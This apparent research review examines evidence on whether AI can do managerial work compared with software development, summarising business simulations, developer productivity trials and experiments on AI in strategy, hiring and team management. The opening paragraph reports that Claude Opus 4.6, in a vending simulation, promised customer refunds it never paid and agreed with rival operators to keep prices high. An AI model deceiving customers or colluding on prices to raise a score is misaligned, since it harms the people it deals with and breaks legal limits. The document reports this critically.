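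Their company, Andon Labs, later made a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended with about $8,000 on average, compared with an estimated $63,000 for a good strategy. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised refunds that it didn't pay and, when competing with other vending machines, agreed with their operators to keep prices up. This behaviour raises the score, but a human manager who fixed prices could face prosecution.

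Anthropic ran the same kind of test with a small real shop in its San Francisco office. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper, but this helped less than making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The supervising agent approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

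Simulations repeat the same situation many times, so they can separate a good strategy from good luck, which is hard to do with real managers. A real shop has customers who behave unpredictably, but Project Vend was a single shop whose customers were AI company employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the AI. The work in both the simulations and Project Vend is closer to shopkeeping than to running a department, because the AI has no staff to hire or keep and nobody argues with it about what the business is for.

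### Few tests of managerial work

Management looks hard for AI partly because few tests measure how well AI does it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that most benchmarks have tested narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports. Developers' work fits that format well. Software also gets more attention because AI companies sell coding tools and use them to build their own models.

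Recent benchmarks haven't filled the gap in evidence on management tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects as well as a professional. By July 2026 the best score had risen from 2.5% to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, but the projects are in areas such as architecture, animation and web apps. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers software engineering and ten other fields, but not management. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the most impact. That is sensible for tracking AI progress, but it means that fields where people already use AI heavily get more tests, which makes AI look strongest there. A model's ability can also vary widely between fields, as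 GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering.

A fair test of AI as a manager would be difficult to build. To find out whether an AI system could run a customer service team, researchers would need many similar teams, some managed by AI and some by humans, and would have to wait months to see who resigned and whether service improved. The staff would have to accept an AI manager, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes. A company could instead give the AI the same records a manager had last year and compare their decisions, but nobody would know how the AI's different choices would have turned out. Experiments with human managers who use AI avoid some of these problems, but they test the manager and the AI together.

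The shortage of tests can also cause real weakness, since a skill that nobody can score is hard to train. Business simulations may change that, because companies can run thousands of simulated shops at once and score the AI by each shop's bank balance. This would train AI to do whatever raises the balance, so companies would also need a way to penalise behaviour such as fixing prices or withholding refunds.

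## Experiments with developers using AI tools

In randomised trials, AI tools have cut the time developers need to write a small, clearly specified program by more than half. But in early 2025 they made experienced developers slower on their own projects. AI has improved a great deal since then and probably helps developers more now. METR tried to measure how much but doesn't trust its results, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Nearly all of these trials measure how people work with AI, so they can't show whether AI could do the work alone.

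### Copilot and other early assistants

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the first well-known trial, which took place in spring 2022. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, a program that answers requests for web pages. A randomly chosen 45 could use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed. Everyone could see the twelve tests the program had to pass, and faster finishers earned more, up to $160.

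Among the 70 of 95 programmers who completed both the task and the survey, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is 56% less time, often reported as "56% faster", though it means working about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89% less time. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

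Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer then tested Copilot on ordinary work, each giving it to a random group of developers before everyone else. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, though according to MIT Sloan the companies designed and ran the trials themselves. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the product.

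Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't would understate Copilot's effect on its users, so Cui and colleagues scaled up the difference. For example, if an offer raises the share of developers using Copilot by 40 percentage points, and the group that got the offer completes 10% more pull requests, the estimated effect on a user is 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25% more pull requests. The intervals in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

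| Company | Trial period | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly above zero on its own. Accenture also abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Its rough estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including it would lower the combined figure to 21%. Evidence on code quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture the code compiled less often. Newer and more junior staff at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot and seemed to gain more from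 it.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, again used a set task, but a more realistic one. In summer 2024, 96 Google engineers had to add a message-logging service to code they had never seen, which consisted of ten files and 474 lines. Half could use three AI features in Google's own code editor. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and AI experience, the estimated time saving was about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

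Completing 26% more pull requests in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each (1 − 1/1.26), so the combined company estimate and the Google estimate agree closely. The agreement may be partly luck, since both intervals are wide. Pull requests also vary in size, because a developer can split one change into two. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) describes a larger gain at ANZ Bank, where a group with Copilot finished tasks 42% faster over six weeks.

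### METR's trial of early 2025

METR wanted to time experienced people doing their real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each, and had strict standards for new code. The trial had four steps:

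1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A computer's coin toss decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developers did the tasks for $150 an hour, usually recording their screens, and reported the time they spent, including any changes a reviewer asked for.
4. Becker and colleagues compared the times, using the forecasts to adjust for how hard each task was.

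On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

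The developers listed their tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not inflate their number. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier studies for counting lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so counting lines would have suggested a large gain.

### Believed and measured speed

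The developers expected AI to make them faster, and after the trial they still believed it had. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and both groups were even further off than the developers. The table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
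| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers predicted how long each task would take fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. One possible reason is that working with AI takes less effort, as some of them said, and easier work may feel quicker.

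People can also underestimate the gain. The Copilot users in Peng and colleagues' trial guessed, on average, that it had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average guess. This suggests that such estimates depend more on people's expectations of a tool than on their experience with it, which is a good reason to distrust developers' survey reports of how much time AI saves them.

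### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.
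- The AI didn't know the unwritten background that developers relied on, such as why a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older data.

The results on task familiarity are the most useful for comparing kinds of work. AI slowed developers down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced than on unfamiliar ones. One developer, who had never used a certain feature of the version control system Git, thought that AI had saved him three hours. Another wrote that in a specialised part of the code that he maintained, there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". However, these comparisons split 16 people's tasks into small groups, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

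Willison offered another explanation, that AI tools take longer to learn than people expect. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier trials had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools. He also pointed out that long experience with AI could make people worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful in a trial even if it were no better. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial couldn't test. One developer is very thin evidence for Willison's explanation, but the trial doesn't rule it out.

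The study had only sixteen developers, and the tasks were somewhat smaller than their usual work. It still shows that AI can be a bad fit for a real, well-documented task if the developer already knows the answer and the tool lacks the background. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the finding to new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI systems.

### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code. In this trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. As before, a coin toss decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

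Both intervals include zero, but METR is more concerned about selection, because the developers and tasks in the trial were no longer typical. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the rules. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

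Holding back tasks in this way can make AI appear to save much less time than it would. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five, an average of 35%. If he holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up most, the average saving on the remaining seven is 24%. If he holds back all five, it is 10%.

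METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with, which is questionable after the first trial, but the data offer some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then made a deliberately generous calculation, assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing and would have resembled the best results in the sample, which gave a saving of 20%. Even that could be too low if the missing tasks were like the one that takes two hours instead of 20.

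METR (2026) also estimated the effect without a control group, by having a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that AI-assisted tasks went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because developers may use an agent for work they wouldn't otherwise have done, and doing such work ten times as fast doesn't produce ten times the value. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey that May.

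### Coding agents and understanding the code

An agent can write nearly all of a program, so recent trials have also tested whether people understand the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

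The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a given part was for. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand the least. Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone to add features to their game using only the chatbot. The agent group did somewhat better, but only because they started with a more complete game, and they did worse after adjusting for that.

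Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small task with a chatbot and one without. They then planted errors in each person's code and asked them to find the errors. People programmed faster with the chatbot, but they searched code they had written themselves 20% faster than code they had generated, and found 11% more of the errors. The chatbot was a fairly small model that failed one of the tasks on its first attempt in all ten trial runs, so the experiment probably understates how much time current AI saves. Stronger AI wouldn't necessarily reduce the loss of understanding, since people would have even less reason to read the code.

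Oertel and colleagues also describe a trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated the coding to it. Two smaller studies had less clear results. In one, with 15 participants, Copilot improved people's work on existing code but not their understanding of it. The other, with 21 participants, found no major difference in understanding.

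Developers can understand their code less well without the code being worse. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a two-stage experiment with 151 people, almost all professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, different participants extended those versions without AI, and there was no consistent difference in how easily they could do so. These results suggest that AI weakens the author's knowledge of the code more than the code itself. That could be expensive for a firm that relies on its developers to catch an agent's mistakes, though all of these experiments used small programs and lasted a few hours at most.

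### Where the gains are largest

The size of the speed-up seems to depend on how well the task is specified, how well the developer knows the code, and how good the tool is.

| Trial | Specification | Developers' knowledge of the code | Tool | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Set task, visible tests | Almost no existing code | Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | Set task, tests | New to them | Google's assistants, 2024 | 21% less time |
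| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary company work | Varied | Copilot, 2022 to 2023 | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks | Very good | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR's follow-up | Developers' own tasks | Probably good | Mostly newer tools, including agents | 18% and 4% less time |

The web server task suited AI well because it had a complete set of tests and, as Becker and colleagues note, the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs. The other trials differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show how much each condition matters. Within METR's first trial, AI slowed people more on familiar work, which is better evidence for the role of knowledge than any comparison between trials.

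*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, which would put a typical developer with AI ahead of about 63% of developers without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not clearly different from zero. Nine studies timed tasks and five counted commits (saved changes) or lines of code, so these differences in measurement may also explain part of the gap between settings.

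Maier and colleagues found no rise in the average effect between 2022 and 2025, even though AI improved greatly. Later studies may have used harder tasks, which would hide the improvement. Most also tested assistants that complete code or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) likewise criticizes the economic research on AI and productivity as confined to first-generation tools. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026.

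Even perfect trials might not produce a single figure for how much AI helps developers. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, while a typical study used only five. Records from GitHub and companies cover far more developers than trials do, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it.

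### A faster developer is still a developer

In a trial of a coding assistant, a developer reads the task, decides what to ask for, checks the result and judges when it is good enough. The trial measures how much sooner that developer finishes. Even a 56% time saving shows only that AI did part of the work or made the rest easier, not what would happen without the developer. To test automation, researchers would need a third group of tasks that an agent does alone, with reviewers judging whether the results are good enough to use.

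In early results from a test of this kind, Becker and colleagues found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from several of the same projects, but usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. These agents came close to automating the tasks in the same period that AI was slowing the developers down. A slowdown or speed-up among people using AI therefore isn't evidence of whether AI can do the work on its own.

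Agents also make time a less reliable measure. Suppose a bug takes a developer an hour to fix. With an agent, she spends ten minutes describing the problem and checking the answer, and does other work during the hour the agent takes to fix it. The task then takes 70 minutes from start to finish, 17% longer than without AI, but it takes up 83% less of her working time. In METR's second trial, some developers who ran agents in parallel couldn't say how long a task had taken them.

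Balepur and colleagues' results also hint at automation. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web development built better games. With the agent, nearly everyone built a good one, so prior skill no longer predicted the quality of the first version. The agent evidently supplied much of the skill, and an employer might not need a trained developer to get a working first version of a simple game with a full list of requirements. But prior skill still predicted who understood the code.

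By Amdahl's law, the effect of a time saving on one task is also limited by that task's share of the whole job. A developer who spends 40% of the week writing code and does it in 56% less time can get through only about 29% more work. METR's tasks didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs, so its figures don't apply to those parts of the week either. A firm could use the extra capacity to build more software or employ fewer developers, and a trial that ends when the task is finished can't show which it would choose.

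## Experiments with AI in managerial and strategic decisions

AI has done well in experiments on several tasks usually considered managerial judgement. In a 2025 contest, the best models were more accurate than experienced managers at predicting which new products would raise the most money. In a large hiring trial, more applicants got and kept jobs after an interview with AI than after one with a recruiter. These results weaken the claim that judgement protects managers from AI, but the evidence is much more limited than for coding. The best-known trials used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and few of the participants ran a team. Researchers have also rarely measured how a decision affected a company's profits.

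### Consultants at BCG

Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report a randomised trial they ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's staff who don't manage others. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

One set of consultants did 18 small tasks involved in inventing and launching a product, which suited GPT-4 well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Below-average performers improved by 43%, and top performers by 17%.

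The other set of consultants had to solve a business problem by combining figures in a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

The drop in correct answers shows that well-trained people often accept a wrong answer from AI on a problem that most of their colleagues can solve unaided. It doesn't show how often AI is wrong about business, because the researchers picked a problem that GPT-4 would fail. MIT Sloan adds that it wasn't obvious to the consultants which tasks were beyond GPT-4. A developer who accepts a bad bug fix will often find out when a test fails, but the consultants had no such test. Current models would probably solve this problem, but they still missed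 key findings when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work.

Better models don't necessarily improve the work of the people who use them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a trial with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, using models of different sizes and generations. On tasks that didn't involve AI agents, access to AI raised the average grade from 3.52 to 4.34 out of 7. More powerful models saved people more time and did better work on their own, but the people using them got no better grades than people using small, early models. A grade of 4.34 leaves room for improvement, so people may have lost some of the better models' quality when they chose what to keep and what to rewrite. If managers do the same, a firm that keeps a manager involved in every piece of work may get faster but not better work as AI improves.

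Bringing specialists together is a large part of many managers' work, and AI can also provide some of the benefit of doing so. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product innovation problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest more technical ideas than their commercial colleagues, and AI helped narrow this difference. People at the company still had to decide which products to develop.

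### Business owners in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit, and the data ruled out gains as large as those in trials of well-defined writing tasks.

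The average combined a gain of just over 15% for entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well with a loss of about 8% for those whose businesses were doing badly. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

The same AI advice can help one business owner and hurt another. In a hypothetical case, an AI suggests five changes to a shop, two of which would each raise profit by 10% and three of which would each lower it by 5%. An owner who picks the two good changes gains 20%, one who tries all five gains 5%, and one who picks two bad ones loses 10%.

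This result is the best experimental support for the theory of Agrawal and colleagues that cheaper predictions make judgement more valuable. It is also the opposite of the result at BCG, where AI helped the weaker consultants most. A likely reason is that a BCG consultant could hand in GPT-4's draft almost unchanged, while a Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide whether the advice fitted the shop and then act on it. But the two trials differ in many other ways, and estimates for subgroups are less certain than averages. An adviser that knew more about each business might also have made fewer bad suggestions, leaving the owner with less to judge. The trial therefore shows that judgement was valuable alongside GPT-4, but not that it will stay valuable alongside much better advisers.

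### Writing and rating business plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could write and rate business plans. They used GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4. The first test had four steps:

1. They took ten plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European accelerator, a programme that funds and mentors new companies. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five.
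2. GPT-3.5 read each entrepreneur's account of the problem the business would solve, then wrote its own solution, market analysis and launch plan.
3. A language model corrected the spelling and grammar of the original plans, so that the AI versions wouldn't win just by having fewer mistakes.
4. A group of 250 people with investment experience rated ten plans each. For each plan they saw either the original or the AI version, without knowing which.

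The business plans GPT-3.5 wrote scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' own, enough to move an average plan to about the 56th percentile. All of the gain came from plans the accelerator had rejected, where the AI version scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. The AI versions of accepted plans scored about the same as the originals. GPT-3.5 could therefore match good entrepreneurs at writing a plan, but the entrepreneurs had already found a problem worth solving, and nobody built any of the businesses.

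In the second test, GPT-3.5 rated 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of the judges, who were professional investors. It agreed with them most about finances (0.57) and least about how innovative the idea was (0.21). The judges didn't agree much with each other either, scoring only 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had several AI models rank business models, using 60 written by AI in one study and 60 from a competition in another. Single ratings were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many ratings came close to those of human experts. Firms use committees to combine opinions in a similar way, but they can get a hundred opinions from an AI model for very little money.

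In both papers, success means agreeing with experts. If the experts share a mistaken view of what makes a good company, an AI system that copies them will score well despite making the same mistake. Checking the predictions against what later happened is a much better test.

### Predicting which ventures would succeed

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran such a test on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in autumn 2025 and had launched after the models' training data ended. The models compared every pair of projects, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. All forecasters worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much the project had raised so far.

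For comparison, 346 people with management experience each made the same kind of prediction for three pairs of projects. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects on paper, without technology, while being filmed. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. Guessing would give a correlation of about 0.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
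|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between the best model and the managers is too large to be due to chance. The gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), because 30 projects is a small sample. Some of the best model's lead is also luck, because it was the top scorer of 19, but four of the five GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

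The comparison was somewhat unfair to people. The 346 managers made about 1,000 predictions in total, so only two or three people judged each pair of projects, and their combined ranking benefits little from pooling judgments. Online participants earning $7.50 also have less at stake than executives, and real investors can question the founders. But managers often do have to choose between projects from a short summary.

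Combining human and AI predictions didn't beat the best model alone, which is a problem for firms that rely on a manager to improve AI forecasts. But a firm wouldn't have known in advance which model to trust, because Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems despite scoring well on most other tests.

Csaszar and colleagues also describe two related studies. In one, by Kanis and colleagues, AI changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but didn't reliably improve their predictions, particularly when they were short of time. In the other, by Allen and McDonald, AI beat people in simplified strategy simulations with known payoffs. Together with the Kickstarter result, these studies suggest that AI may be better at forecasting than at helping people forecast.

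Some strategy scholars, such as Felin and Zenger, object that good strategy depends on new theories about what could work, which data on past cases can't supply. The Kickstarter contest doesn't test this objection, because the founders had already invented the products. But experienced managers did little better than chance in the contest, which counts against a weaker claim many managers would make, that experience gives them a feel for which ideas will sell.

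### Job interviews

Interviewing applicants is a task that managers share with recruiters, and it depends on conversation and reading people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested AI interviewers with 70,000 people who had applied for customer service jobs through the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. The experiment randomly assigned each applicant to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then assessed the interview and the result of a standard test, and decided whom to hire.

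According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. About 60% of the recruiters surveyed at the firm had expected AI interviews to be lower quality.

Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which suggests that the rise in offers was not simply due to recruiters being lenient toward candidates interviewed by AI. The increases of 18% and 17% also imply that about the same share of new workers stayed for a month. Chicago Booth reports that workers hired after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The safest conclusion is that AI interviews led to more hires of about the same quality.

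Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency. Human recruiters vary in what they ask and how well they listen, so applicants' interviews differ partly because of the recruiter. The AI covered the same topics each time while still responding to what the applicant said, and it collected more information relevant to hiring. This advantage is largest where a firm conducts thousands of similar interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the trial covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job, and a company looking for a finance director may interview only five people.

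Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human ones, and technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In an earlier version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), recruiters gave more weight to test scores when AI had done the interview. The trial automated the collection of information but left the decision with people, who became the bottleneck.

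### AI in charge of a team

Some researchers have given AI the job of assigning and reviewing work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested GPT-5 as the manager of 20 simulated projects, where it could give tasks to human or AI workers. It struggled to complete the work, meet deadlines and respect the project's constraints all at once. Tasks assigned to people often held up the tasks that depended on them, and a version of the AI manager that assigned everything at the start reduced these delays.

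Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether AI workers produce better output when their AI manager can reject their work. Teams of five AI agents, built from models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote business reports about 43 laptops. In one version of each team, the manager could send work back for revision up to twice, while in the other it could only comment. A panel of AI models rated the reports.

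In an experiment by Agachan and colleagues, teams of AI workers wrote clearer and more useful reports when their manager could only comment than when the manager had authority over them. First drafts were equally good in both versions, but the reports got worse with revision, filling up with words like "may" and "could". The teams checked technical facts almost perfectly either way. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality if the manager can verify the work and harms it if the manager can only give opinions. AI workers tend to give in to criticism, so human staff might react differently. Agachan and colleagues also report an experiment in which an AI manager coordinated human workers through messages alone and raised their team's performance.

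There is less evidence on AI in charge of real employees. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulations, put Claude in charge of a San Francisco shop with human staff. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that Claude dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It acted slowly because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory. One shop without a comparison group can't show how well Claude manages, but it does show that AI can already carry out a dismissal.

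Managers' skills may be useful for running teams of AI agents. In the laboratory experiment in NBER's *Leadership Skills*, people led both human teams and teams of AI agents on problems where each team member held part of the information. Those who did well with AI teams also did well with human ones. This gives managers an advantage over developers only if they have more of this skill, and lead developers who coordinate staff and direct coding agents may have plenty of it.

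### The document, the decision and responsibility for it

A decision involves preparing an analysis, making the choice, and answering for the result. Most of these experiments measured the analysis.

| Experiment | AI used | What the researchers measured | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quality, speed and correctness of consultants' work | Nobody acted on the work |
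| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Revenue and profit | The business owner |
| Csaszar and colleagues, business plans | GPT-3.5 | Investors' opinions, agreement with judges | Nobody invested on the results |
| Csaszar and colleagues, Kickstarter | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Accuracy of predictions | Nobody invested on the results |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI voice agents | Offers, retention and productivity | Human recruiters |

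The body of research on coding is larger, its studies are easier to compare, and it includes trials with thousands of developers doing their ordinary jobs. Of the trials in the table, only the Kenyan and hiring trials measured the results of real decisions, and AI did not make the decisions in either. No trial here compares an AI system with a manager at setting a department's budget.

Somebody has to answer for a decision, which is a good reason to keep some managers, but it protects fewer jobs than people often argue. A firm can dismiss a manager or withhold a bonus, which gives the manager a reason to be careful, and it can do neither to an AI system. However, one manager can answer for choices that ten people used to prepare, just as chief executives already answer for choices they never saw. The argument also applies to developers, who answer for the code they approve even if an agent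 wrote it.

Managers seem to want people involved in complex work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers at 1,435 German firms considered a hypothetical choice between hiring a junior employee and using AI, with task complexity varied at random. When tasks were more complex, managers were less likely to choose AI and thought human oversight of its output more important. These answers reflect what managers believe about AI and what they said they would do, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do or of what the firms will do when it gets cheaper.

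Keeping a person responsible also works only if that person checks the work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in human resources and finance the same five documents with deliberate errors. Some managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, others from an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across all participants, the labels made no clear difference.

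Before the experiment, 23% of 1,261 surveyed managers said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Among these managers, the "AI employee" label led to 16% fewer errors caught and 44% more requests for someone else to review the document than the "AI tool" label did. They also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI system. One manager told the researchers that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

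This result comes from a preliminary paper with fewer than 300 people split between three labels, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it weakens the argument from accountability. A firm could keep a manager to answer for AI's decisions and find that the manager checks them less carefully and feels less responsible for them.

### Whether people accept AI decisions

In the hiring trial, 78% of applicants who could choose picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores did so more often. This is some evidence against another possible protection for managers, that staff might refuse to be judged or directed by AI. Applicants rated the AI as less natural, but those it interviewed reported gender discrimination half as often.

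Applicants elsewhere may be less willing to be interviewed by AI. In *Better Together* (2025), which describes a separate pair of hiring experiments, the employer invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Applicants drop out of hiring for many reasons, and the experiment had no comparison group invited to a human interview, so the low number may not be due to AI.

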